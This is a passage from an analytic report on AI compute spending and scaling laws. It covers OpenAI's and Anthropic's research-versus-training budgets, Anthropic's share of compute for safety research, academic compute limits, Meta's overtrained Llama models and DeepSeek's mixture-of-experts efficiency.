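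Anthropic has similar incentives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it automates its own research, and that it won't slow down alone, though it did delay a training run in November. Krishna Rao, its finance chief, has said the company protects a minimum level of compute for model development even when this makes customers harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

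Whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's spending is at least partly visible, and it shows how much of the compute the company gathers for the sake of safety goes to safety research.

### Where the compute goes

In 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI worked this out from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion as that year's share of research costs that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed the costs were spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research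 from training, Epoch added the two together, for a total of $5 billion.

It then estimated the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give about $390 million. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that to dollars. The final runs, including GPT-4.5, totaled roughly $500 million.

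| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users (inference) | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Besides experiments, the middle row includes generating artificial training data, basic research and training models that OpenAI never released. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the numbers for the last quarter of that year are projections. The figures also exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, they would have to be very wrong for the final training runs to be the biggest item.

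Final training runs also take a minority of research and development compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that both firms published when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of this compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Both firms spent far less in total than OpenAI, with MiniMax spending $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Companies behind the frontier ought to need fewer experiments, because they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain.

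Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much compute goes to safety. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In the part of that research and development led by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic did not separate experiments from final runs, so the table above has no figure comparable to its 6%.

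The closest comparison comes from Anthropic's IPO filing of October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute spending in much the same way in 2024, though its bill for that whole year was smaller than Anthropic's for those six months. Anthropic was still spending mostly on research and development even though its sales had grown and Claude had a large paying market.

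If research and development used about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety research used about 4% of the total. At the spending rate of early 2026, that 4% comes to very roughly $350 million over six months, which is a large sum for safety research and nearly the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run.

The 6%, which Anthropic calls conservative, excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for classifiers that screen for misuse. The company also says that safety research needs less compute than training a frontier model. For example, *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap using about $18,000 of compute, while two people had closed 23% in a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.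 Safety research that uses little compute may therefore, like other small experiments, produce results that don't hold at larger scale. The 6% is also based on a single week, and a large training run that week would have lowered it.

Anthropic tracks these shares partly because governments or rival companies might one day want to check them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Checking how a company uses its compute is harder than counting chips. A summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, notes that outsiders would need the category definitions and would have to reclassify a random sample themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a slowdown in which a company cuts capabilities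 research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They think a company under pressure could cheat a simple version of the scheme, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

### Why experiments cost more than the final run

OpenAI's figures seem to clash with how it planned GPT-4, using small runs that could together cost as little as 1% of the final one. If such runs can guide a big one, it is odd for a company to spend nine times as much on preparation as on the run itself.

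The 1% covers a forecast for an existing recipe. Finding the recipe takes much more compute. Suppose a team tests each idea in four runs, with 1/1,000, 1/300, 1/100 and 1/30 of the final run's compute. Each idea then takes about 5% of the final run's compute. Twenty ideas take nearly as much as the final run, and 200 take more than nine times as much, which is about OpenAI's ratio. A frontier company has many more than 200 ideas it might try in data, architecture, optimizers and reinforcement learning.

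Most of that compute goes to the largest of the four runs, which a team can't safely skip because an improvement that helps a tiny model may fade or reverse in a bigger one. A technique that doesn't help a small model may also help a larger one, as writing out the reasoning before an answer did. Testing at several sizes shows whether the gain is growing or shrinking. Tuning takes additional compute. If each trial used a thousandth of the final run's compute, the 256 combinations of settings that Lourie, Cho and colleagues needed would use about a quarter as much compute as the final run.

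The results of experiments also stay useful for longer than a single model. A stronger model may replace the model from a final training run within months, but a better optimizer or a cleaner dataset improves every later run, and a more efficient design lowers the cost of serving users.

Then there is the balance between people and chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

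progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Multiplying labour by four while compute stays the same raises the rate of progress only 2.1 times, because ideas pile up waiting for chips. Multiplying both by four raises it fourfold. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to buy them more compute in proportion. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for such purchases. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

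Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending on compute. Chips sit idle between experiments, and failed or badly written experiments waste time, while engineers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final training run.

OpenAI has kept increasing its total compute budget. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, and reports in its guide to who uses AI chips that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026. Anthropic's spending started lower and is growing faster. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

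### What was left for universities

No university can match budgets like these, and the gap was already wide before ChatGPT. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when industry models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. The share of new American AI PhDs going into industry also rose, from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

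In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their equipment, then timed training runs on similar hardware to measure what researchers could still do. A billion-parameter model that its developers had trained in three days on 64 chips took 18 days on four. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3 needed about 170 times as much compute, so the same four chips would have taken more than eight years to train it, if it had fitted on them.

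University teams adapted by leaving the most expensive research to companies. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive topics, especially in work on large general-purpose models. Academics turned to models that companies had already trained and released. In an early example from March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's smallest Llama model to follow instructions.

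Scarce compute also made efficiency a natural subject for university researchers. In 2022 a Stanford team devised FlashAttention, which speeds up transformers by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory, without changing the result. In 2023 a University of Washington team showed how to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. Companies benefited from this work as much as universities did, because a method that saves memory on a few chips usually also does so on tens of thousands.

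A third line of work checked what companies had reported. Stanford researchers critiqued claims of emergent abilities, Lourie and colleagues at New York University tested scaling laws, and Porian and colleagues, a team led at Tel Aviv University, corrected OpenAI's 2020 experiments. None of these projects required training a very large model. This work is valuable, and companies have little reason to do it themselves, but it depends on what they release. OpenAI released too little about GPT-4 for anyone to check its forecast.

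Some academics have pooled resources to train large models again. Marin, the open project behind the Delphi models, grew out of Stanford and has used chips that Google provides for research. Its largest Delphi run took about a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 six years earlier.

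## Meta's Llama: training past the optimum to save on use

The Llama model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned for less than $600 had 7 billion parameters, and Meta had deliberately trained it on about seven times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterward. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, argued that a developer with a target level of performance should therefore prefer the model that is fastest to run, even if a larger one would take less compute to train.

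### What a model costs over its lifetime

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. If a model will process T tokens for its users, its lifetime compute is

6ND + 2NT

The developer fixes a target loss and looks for the N and D that reach it with the smallest total. If T is zero, the answer is the Chinchilla split. As T grows, a smaller model becomes more attractive, although it needs more training text to reach the same loss.

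The corrected loss formula from Besiroglu and colleagues puts Chinchilla's loss 0.1567 nats above the irreducible loss. A model with 30 billion parameters can match that loss if it trains on about 5 trillion tokens. Its size term, 482.01/N^0.3478, is 0.1094, which leaves 0.0473 for the data term, 2085.43/D^0.3658. Training it takes 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50% more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³. But each served token takes 60 billion operations instead of 140 billion, so the savings offset the extra 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP after roughly 3.9 trillion served tokens. A service that handled 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in about 13 months.

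The models in this table all have Chinchilla's predicted loss. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total after 1 trillion served tokens | Total after 10 trillion | Total after 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 106 |
| 30 billion | 5.0 trillion | 9.0 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 69 |
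| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 59 |

Shrinking the model from 70 to 50 billion parameters adds almost no training compute, but shrinking it from 30 to 20 billion more than doubles the compute and is worthwhile only if the model will be used very heavily. Below about 11 billion parameters, the formula has no solution because the size term alone exceeds 0.1567.

Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Using a 13.6-billion-parameter model instead, trained on 2.84 times as much text, would cut total compute by 28%. They used DeepMind's original constants, which came from the faulty fit and gave the larger model too much training text. With the corrected constants and a starting point of 20 tokens per parameter, the same change in size would save about 40%.

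Counting operations also understates the cost of serving. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and with few requests to process together, the chips may do as little as 1% of the arithmetic they can do, compared with 40 to 60% in training. Sardana and colleagues estimated that at 2 trillion served tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model uses only 1.3% more operations than the model of equal quality that uses the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality. A busy service can process many users' requests together and should do better than 1%, so the 36% is probably near the high end.

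The method's weak point is that a developer has to guess demand before training starts. Guessing too high wastes training compute, and guessing too low leaves the developer with a model that is expensive to run. The calculation also assumes that two models with the same loss will be used equally, although the smaller one answers faster and might be used more.

The best model size also depends on how many times users let the model try each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) minimises 6ND + 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts per problem. A small model can make more attempts for the same compute, so the best choice is a much smaller model with much more training than Chinchilla's rule prescribes.

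### From LLaMA to Llama 3

The first LLaMA family had four sizes. Meta trained the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and those with 33 and 65 billion on 1.4 trillion. The largest was close to compute-optimal, at about 21 tokens per parameter, so only the smaller models were trained far past the optimum. Touvron and colleagues noted that under DeepMind's scaling law, a 10-billion-parameter model should be trained on 200 billion tokens, yet their 7-billion model was still improving after 1 trillion.

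The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training compute, and it could run on a single graphics card. Meta used only publicly available text, which included just 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google had used up to 2 terabytes of books. Touvron and colleagues thought this difference might explain why the 65-billion-parameter model scored a few points below Chinchilla on MMLU.

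Meta trained its models further past the compute optimum with each generation. For three of its small models, the next table shows the compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss, calculated with the corrected formula.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size of the equivalent compute-optimal model | Training compute, relative to that model | Served tokens needed to recover the extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
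| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 149 | 15 billion | 1.4 times | 0.7 trillion |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 286 | 20 billion | 1.9 times | 1.5 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 1,875 | 34 billion | 5.5 times | 11 trillion |

Meta published the weights (the trained parameters) of these models, so outsiders could run them on their own machines. Meta paid for all the extra training, but many of the savings went to them. A company minimising only its own costs would have had less reason to train the 8-billion-parameter model for so long.

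For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta aimed for the compute-optimal size. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta used DeepMind's fixed-budget method on models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, then extended the fitted line 3,800-fold, to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The difference had little effect on loss, because the curves of loss against model size became flatter around their lowest point as the budget grew.

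Meta's fit implies about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Part of the gap arises because Meta found that the best number of tokens grows with compute, C, as C^0.53, so the ratio rises slowly as compute increases. The printed formula, 0.29 × C^0.53, gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens for this budget. Rounding doesn't fully explain the shortfall, so other teams would be safer repeating the experiment than using the formula.

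The 405-billion-parameter model took a lot of compute to run, at 810 billion operations per token, but Meta also used it to improve the smaller models during post-training. This kind of use can justify a model's size even if few customers use it directly.

Text quality mattered as well as quantity. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 69.4% on MMLU, above Chinchilla's 67.6%, although the corrected formula predicts a higher loss for it (2.02 nats against 1.97). Fine-tuning and better data probably made up the difference. Meta also used scaling laws to choose its data. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used the results to predict how a large model would perform. About half the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

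Meta couldn't always rely on small models to predict how large ones would respond to a change in training. In one experiment, it added the training questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to the last stage of pretraining. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the test by 24% but barely changed the 405-billion-parameter model's score.

### How far over-training works

DeepMind had fitted its law almost entirely to models trained on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so nobody could be sure that it held at Meta's ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test this. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, and at up to 1,000 in larger ones. But it fell more slowly than a curve fitted to ordinary ratios predicted. The 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example would therefore probably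 need more than 5 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla, and Llama 3 8B is probably equivalent to a model with fewer than 34 billion parameters.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether a team could forecast the loss of an over-trained model. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

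L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

Here a, b and η are fitted constants. Changing M moves the line for reducible loss up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so a given degree of over-training wastes the same proportion of compute at every scale. With an exponent η of about 0.18, close to DeepMind's corrected values, training on four times the best ratio raises the reducible loss by only 3% for the same compute. The increase is about 20% at 32 times the best ratio and about 35% at Llama 3 8B's ratio.

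Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five models with at most 411 million parameters, only one of which was over-trained. The fitted formula predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7%. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together. They could also predict the average error over 17 tasks, but the error on a single task was much harder to predict. For HellaSwag, where the task is to continue an everyday scene, the predicted error was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text.

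They did not test what happens after fine-tuning, which almost every commercial model goes through. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a copy with half the training.

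Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and explain it by models becoming more fragile as pretraining continues. They trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, the benefit of more pretraining outweighs the added damage, but eventually the damage is greater. When models were fine-tuned with small learning rates, extra pretraining began to hurt them later or not at all, though a model that changes less may also learn less from fine-tuning.

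This is a warning for developers of small models, but it doesn't show that Meta trained Llama for too long. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than Llama 3 8B's. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Nobody knows whether the ratio sets the threshold. The learning rate may matter more. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) traces the fragility to the way developers lower that rate during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher peak learning rate, or an optimizer that seeks parameters less sensitive to small changes, reduced the fragility of models with 60 million parameters. If that works at larger sizes, developers could keep the cheaper small models and avoid most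 of the harm.

### Llama 4, Behemoth and the new laboratory

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, which lowered the cost of serving in a second way. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 17 billion parameters for each token. Meta had rejected this design for Llama 3 because it wanted stable training. Meta also announced Behemoth, which *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) describes as a model with 288 billion active parameters, used to train other models. The 405-billion-parameter model had played the same role for Llama 3.

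Meta did not release Behemoth as expected, and the reported reasons come mainly from unnamed people. Most accounts of the delay draw on a Wall Street Journal report from May 2025, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*. Nusca (2025), summarising that report in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, writes that engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially, and that the release had slipped from April to June and then to "fall or later". Nusca adds that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* also mentions doubts and growing tension within the company. An earlier report in The Information, relayed by Jaiswal (2025) in *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, said that Llama 4 itself had been late because it fell short of Meta's expectations in reasoning and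 mathematics.

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs, all the models". But Behemoth is poor evidence about scaling laws. Without a published loss curve, outsiders can't tell whether its loss was higher than Meta had forecast, or whether it matched the forecast and the model still disappointed at reasoning.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in AI. Yann LeCun, who had founded its research laboratory in 2013, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. Meta did not release Behemoth that autumn. The timing suggests that Llama 4's troubles prompted the reorganisation, though the reasons for it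 are less well documented than the changes themselves.

The new division develops a series of models called Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, from July 2026, presents that model as performing better for a given cost, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announces that the September version is available through the company's coding product and a paid interface for developers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that the weights Meta released in October belong to the version before September's. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta considers the open model less capable than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released earlier that week. By late 2026 Meta was selling access to its newer models and giving away an older one, a change from 2024, when it gave away its best language model.

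The open model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At two operations per active parameter, it needs about 84 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of what the 405-billion-parameter Llama needed. Users still have to hold all 816 billion parameters in memory, which takes two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use. Meta now sells access to its models and does more of the computation itself, so it has a stronger reason than in the Llama years to keep the number of active parameters low.

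## DeepSeek: more capability from limited compute

Muse Spark Open activates only about a twentieth of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had drawn worldwide attention to this kind of design in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests. American export controls kept DeepSeek from getting Nvidia's best chips, so it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version made for the Chinese market. The H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by the company's staff (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek therefore had to get more out of each chip, and it had begun a year earlier by fitting its own scaling laws.

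### The 2024 scaling study

DeepSeek published its study in January 2024. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), in a later revision, DeepSeek took eight compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tried about ten splits between model size and data at each, much as DeepMind had done for Chinchilla. It also fitted laws for two settings that teams usually tune by trial and error, the batch size B (in tokens) and the learning rate η:

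B = 0.292 × C^0.327

η = 0.312 × C^−0.125

DeepSeek's formulas imply that a team with ten times the compute should make the batch 2.1 times larger and the learning rate a quarter lower. The team therefore doesn't have to search for these settings at full size. The formulas also keep the small runs well tuned, which matters because poor tuning had helped to distort OpenAI's 2020 law. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* fitted similar formulas and got batch sizes within 60% of DeepSeek's, though the learning rates differed by a factor of two or three.

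In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at StepFun, another Chinese developer, ran a harder test of DeepSeek's formulas for learning rate and batch size, training 3,700 models using nearly a million H800-hours. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, DeepSeek's settings gave a loss 0.93% above the best found by an exhaustive search, while StepFun's own formulas came within 0.09%. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, closing a 0.93% gap would take roughly a quarter more compute. DeepSeek's formulas use only total compute, but StepFun found that the best learning rate depends on parameters and tokens separately, and the best batch size mainly on tokens. DeepSeek's settings are therefore probably least reliable for heavily over-trained models like the 1-billion-parameter one.

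On DeepSeek's main dataset, the best model size grew as C^0.524 and the best amount of data as C^0.476, where C is training compute. This was close to DeepMind's equal split. On OpenWebText2, a public collection of web pages, the exponent for model size was 0.578, which DeepSeek attributed to the better quality of that text. A thousandfold increase in compute would make the best model 37 times larger under the first exponent and 54 times larger under the second. A team that cleans up its data would therefore need to refit its scaling law before a big run.

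Porian and colleagues doubt the explanation. They too studied OpenWebText2, but their exponent was much closer to 0.5 than DeepSeek's. They suspect, though nobody has settled the question, that DeepSeek used up the text in this small collection and repeated some of it, which would make extra data look less useful than it was.

### How sparsity enters the scaling laws

Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The other experts do no computation for that token, so training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, however many parameters the model has in total.

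DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts in a layer and picks 8 for each token, alongside a shared expert that processes every token. The table compares it with other models. The figures for Mixtral, by the French company Mistral, come from *Assembly of Experts* (2025), and those for Kimi K2, by the Beijing company Moonshot, come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

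| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Share active | Training operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 | 13 | 28% | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 | 21 | 9% | 126 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 | 405 | 100% | 2,430 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 222 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% | 196 |

Adding parameters can improve a model even when each token uses only a fraction of them. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Google researchers raised the number of experts from 2 to 256 while holding the compute per token fixed. The model grew to 14.7 billion parameters, and its loss fell each time the number of experts doubled.

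At Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, added sparsity to the Chinchilla formula. They define sparsity, S, as the fraction of experts that stay idle:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ × N^γ)

N is the total number of parameters, and 1 − S is roughly the share that is active. The fourth term lets that share affect the loss directly, and the fifth lets its effect depend on the model's size. Greater sparsity also leaves fewer active parameters, so each token takes less compute and a team can train on more tokens with the same compute budget.

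With training compute fixed and no limit on total size, sparser models always reached a lower loss. The best ones had more total parameters but fewer active ones, and trained on more text. If memory limits the total size, there is a best level of sparsity, because having too few active parameters eventually raises the loss. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models with equal loss did equally well on tests of world knowledge and common sense, but sparse ones did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks. Writing out the reasoning before an answer, which adds computation, helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

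Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, measured the saving directly in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models and calculated how many times more compute a dense model needs than a mixture-of-experts model to reach the same loss. This ratio rose as a power law as the share of active experts fell, and it also rose with the compute budget. Their formula predicted a saving of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. They then built such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

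Abnar and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra sparsity lowered loss by about the same amount at every compute budget. The two findings are compatible because loss curves flatten as compute grows, so the same fall in loss is equivalent to a larger proportional increase in compute in a bigger run.

Counting operations leaves out much of the work a cluster of chips does. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) again reports that more sparsity lowers the best achievable loss at every budget tested, but the design with the fewest operations may not be the fastest to train. With more experts, the router makes more comparisons, and the chips load more parameters and exchange more messages. Each expert also receives fewer tokens at a time, eventually too few to keep a chip busy.

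### Training DeepSeek-V3

Exchanging messages between chips was a particular problem on the H800. Experts are stored on different chips, so the system has to send each token to its experts and bring the results back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the two to overlap and limited each token to experts on at most four machines. They also balanced the load across experts by having the training program slightly lower the router's scores for overloaded experts and slightly raise them for underused ones after every update.

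Most of the multiplications in DeepSeek-V3's training used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. DeepSeek first tried this on two smaller models, training them on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. Another change reduced the memory needed to serve the model. For each token in a conversation, it stores 70 kilobytes of intermediate results, compared with 516 for Llama 3 405B.

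DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twelfth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model. This comparison favors DeepSeek, though, because Llama uses all its parameters for every token.

The widely cited $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 is an estimate based on GPU time. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The estimate multiplies the total, 2.788 million GPU-hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

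DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of gathering text and buying a cluster. Post-training used examples from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, and the figure excludes the cost of developing those models. If the final run took 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, all of that compute cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. This is only a guess based on two other companies, but even $45 million is less than 1% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024.

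### The market reaction of January 2025

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 alarmed investors. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

The investors who sold reasoned that if a small company could train a leading model for a few million dollars, the industry had ordered far too many chips. The opposite view is that companies will buy more chips, because cheaper AI is worth using for more things. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption for the same reason.

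The disagreement is about how much demand for AI grows when each task needs less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a task falls to a tenth of what it was. If customers then use AI for five times as many tasks, they need half as many chips, but if they use it for thirty times as many, they need three times as many chips.

Spending since then favours the second reading. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was more than twenty times its bill for all of 2023. This doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, since budgets were already rising quickly and companies found new uses for compute. But anyone who expected efficient models to shrink demand for chips was wrong about the next two years. The $5.6 million figure was also a poor reason to sell, because it didn't cover the full cost of developing a model like V3.

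### Chinese open models in late 2026

R1 itself had little direct effect on business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think two of its successors, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) places K3 in the world's top tier on several independent evaluations. It also describes a preview of DeepSeek-V4 that came close to American flagship models on some tests at a much lower price.

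Estimates of the remaining gap depend on the measure. A Mozilla report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts it at four months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%. The four-month estimate is more informative, because China Daily is a state newspaper and a small difference in scores can hide a large one on the hardest tasks.

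Some of DeepSeek's efficiency may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American officials that Chinese companies could use American models this way to train cheaper ones. A developer that did this would save compute partly because a rival had already used it. Governments are also taking a closer interest. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report an American order restricting DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese proposal to require approval before companies share frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology.

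### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

DeepSeek's savings are part of a long trend of rising algorithmic efficiency, in which better methods or data let a team reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers measure how fast other developers catch up by choosing a level of capability and tracking the least training compute that has reached it by each date. They measure progress at the frontier by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody trains that model with last year's methods, so the estimate depends on extrapolating a scaling curve.

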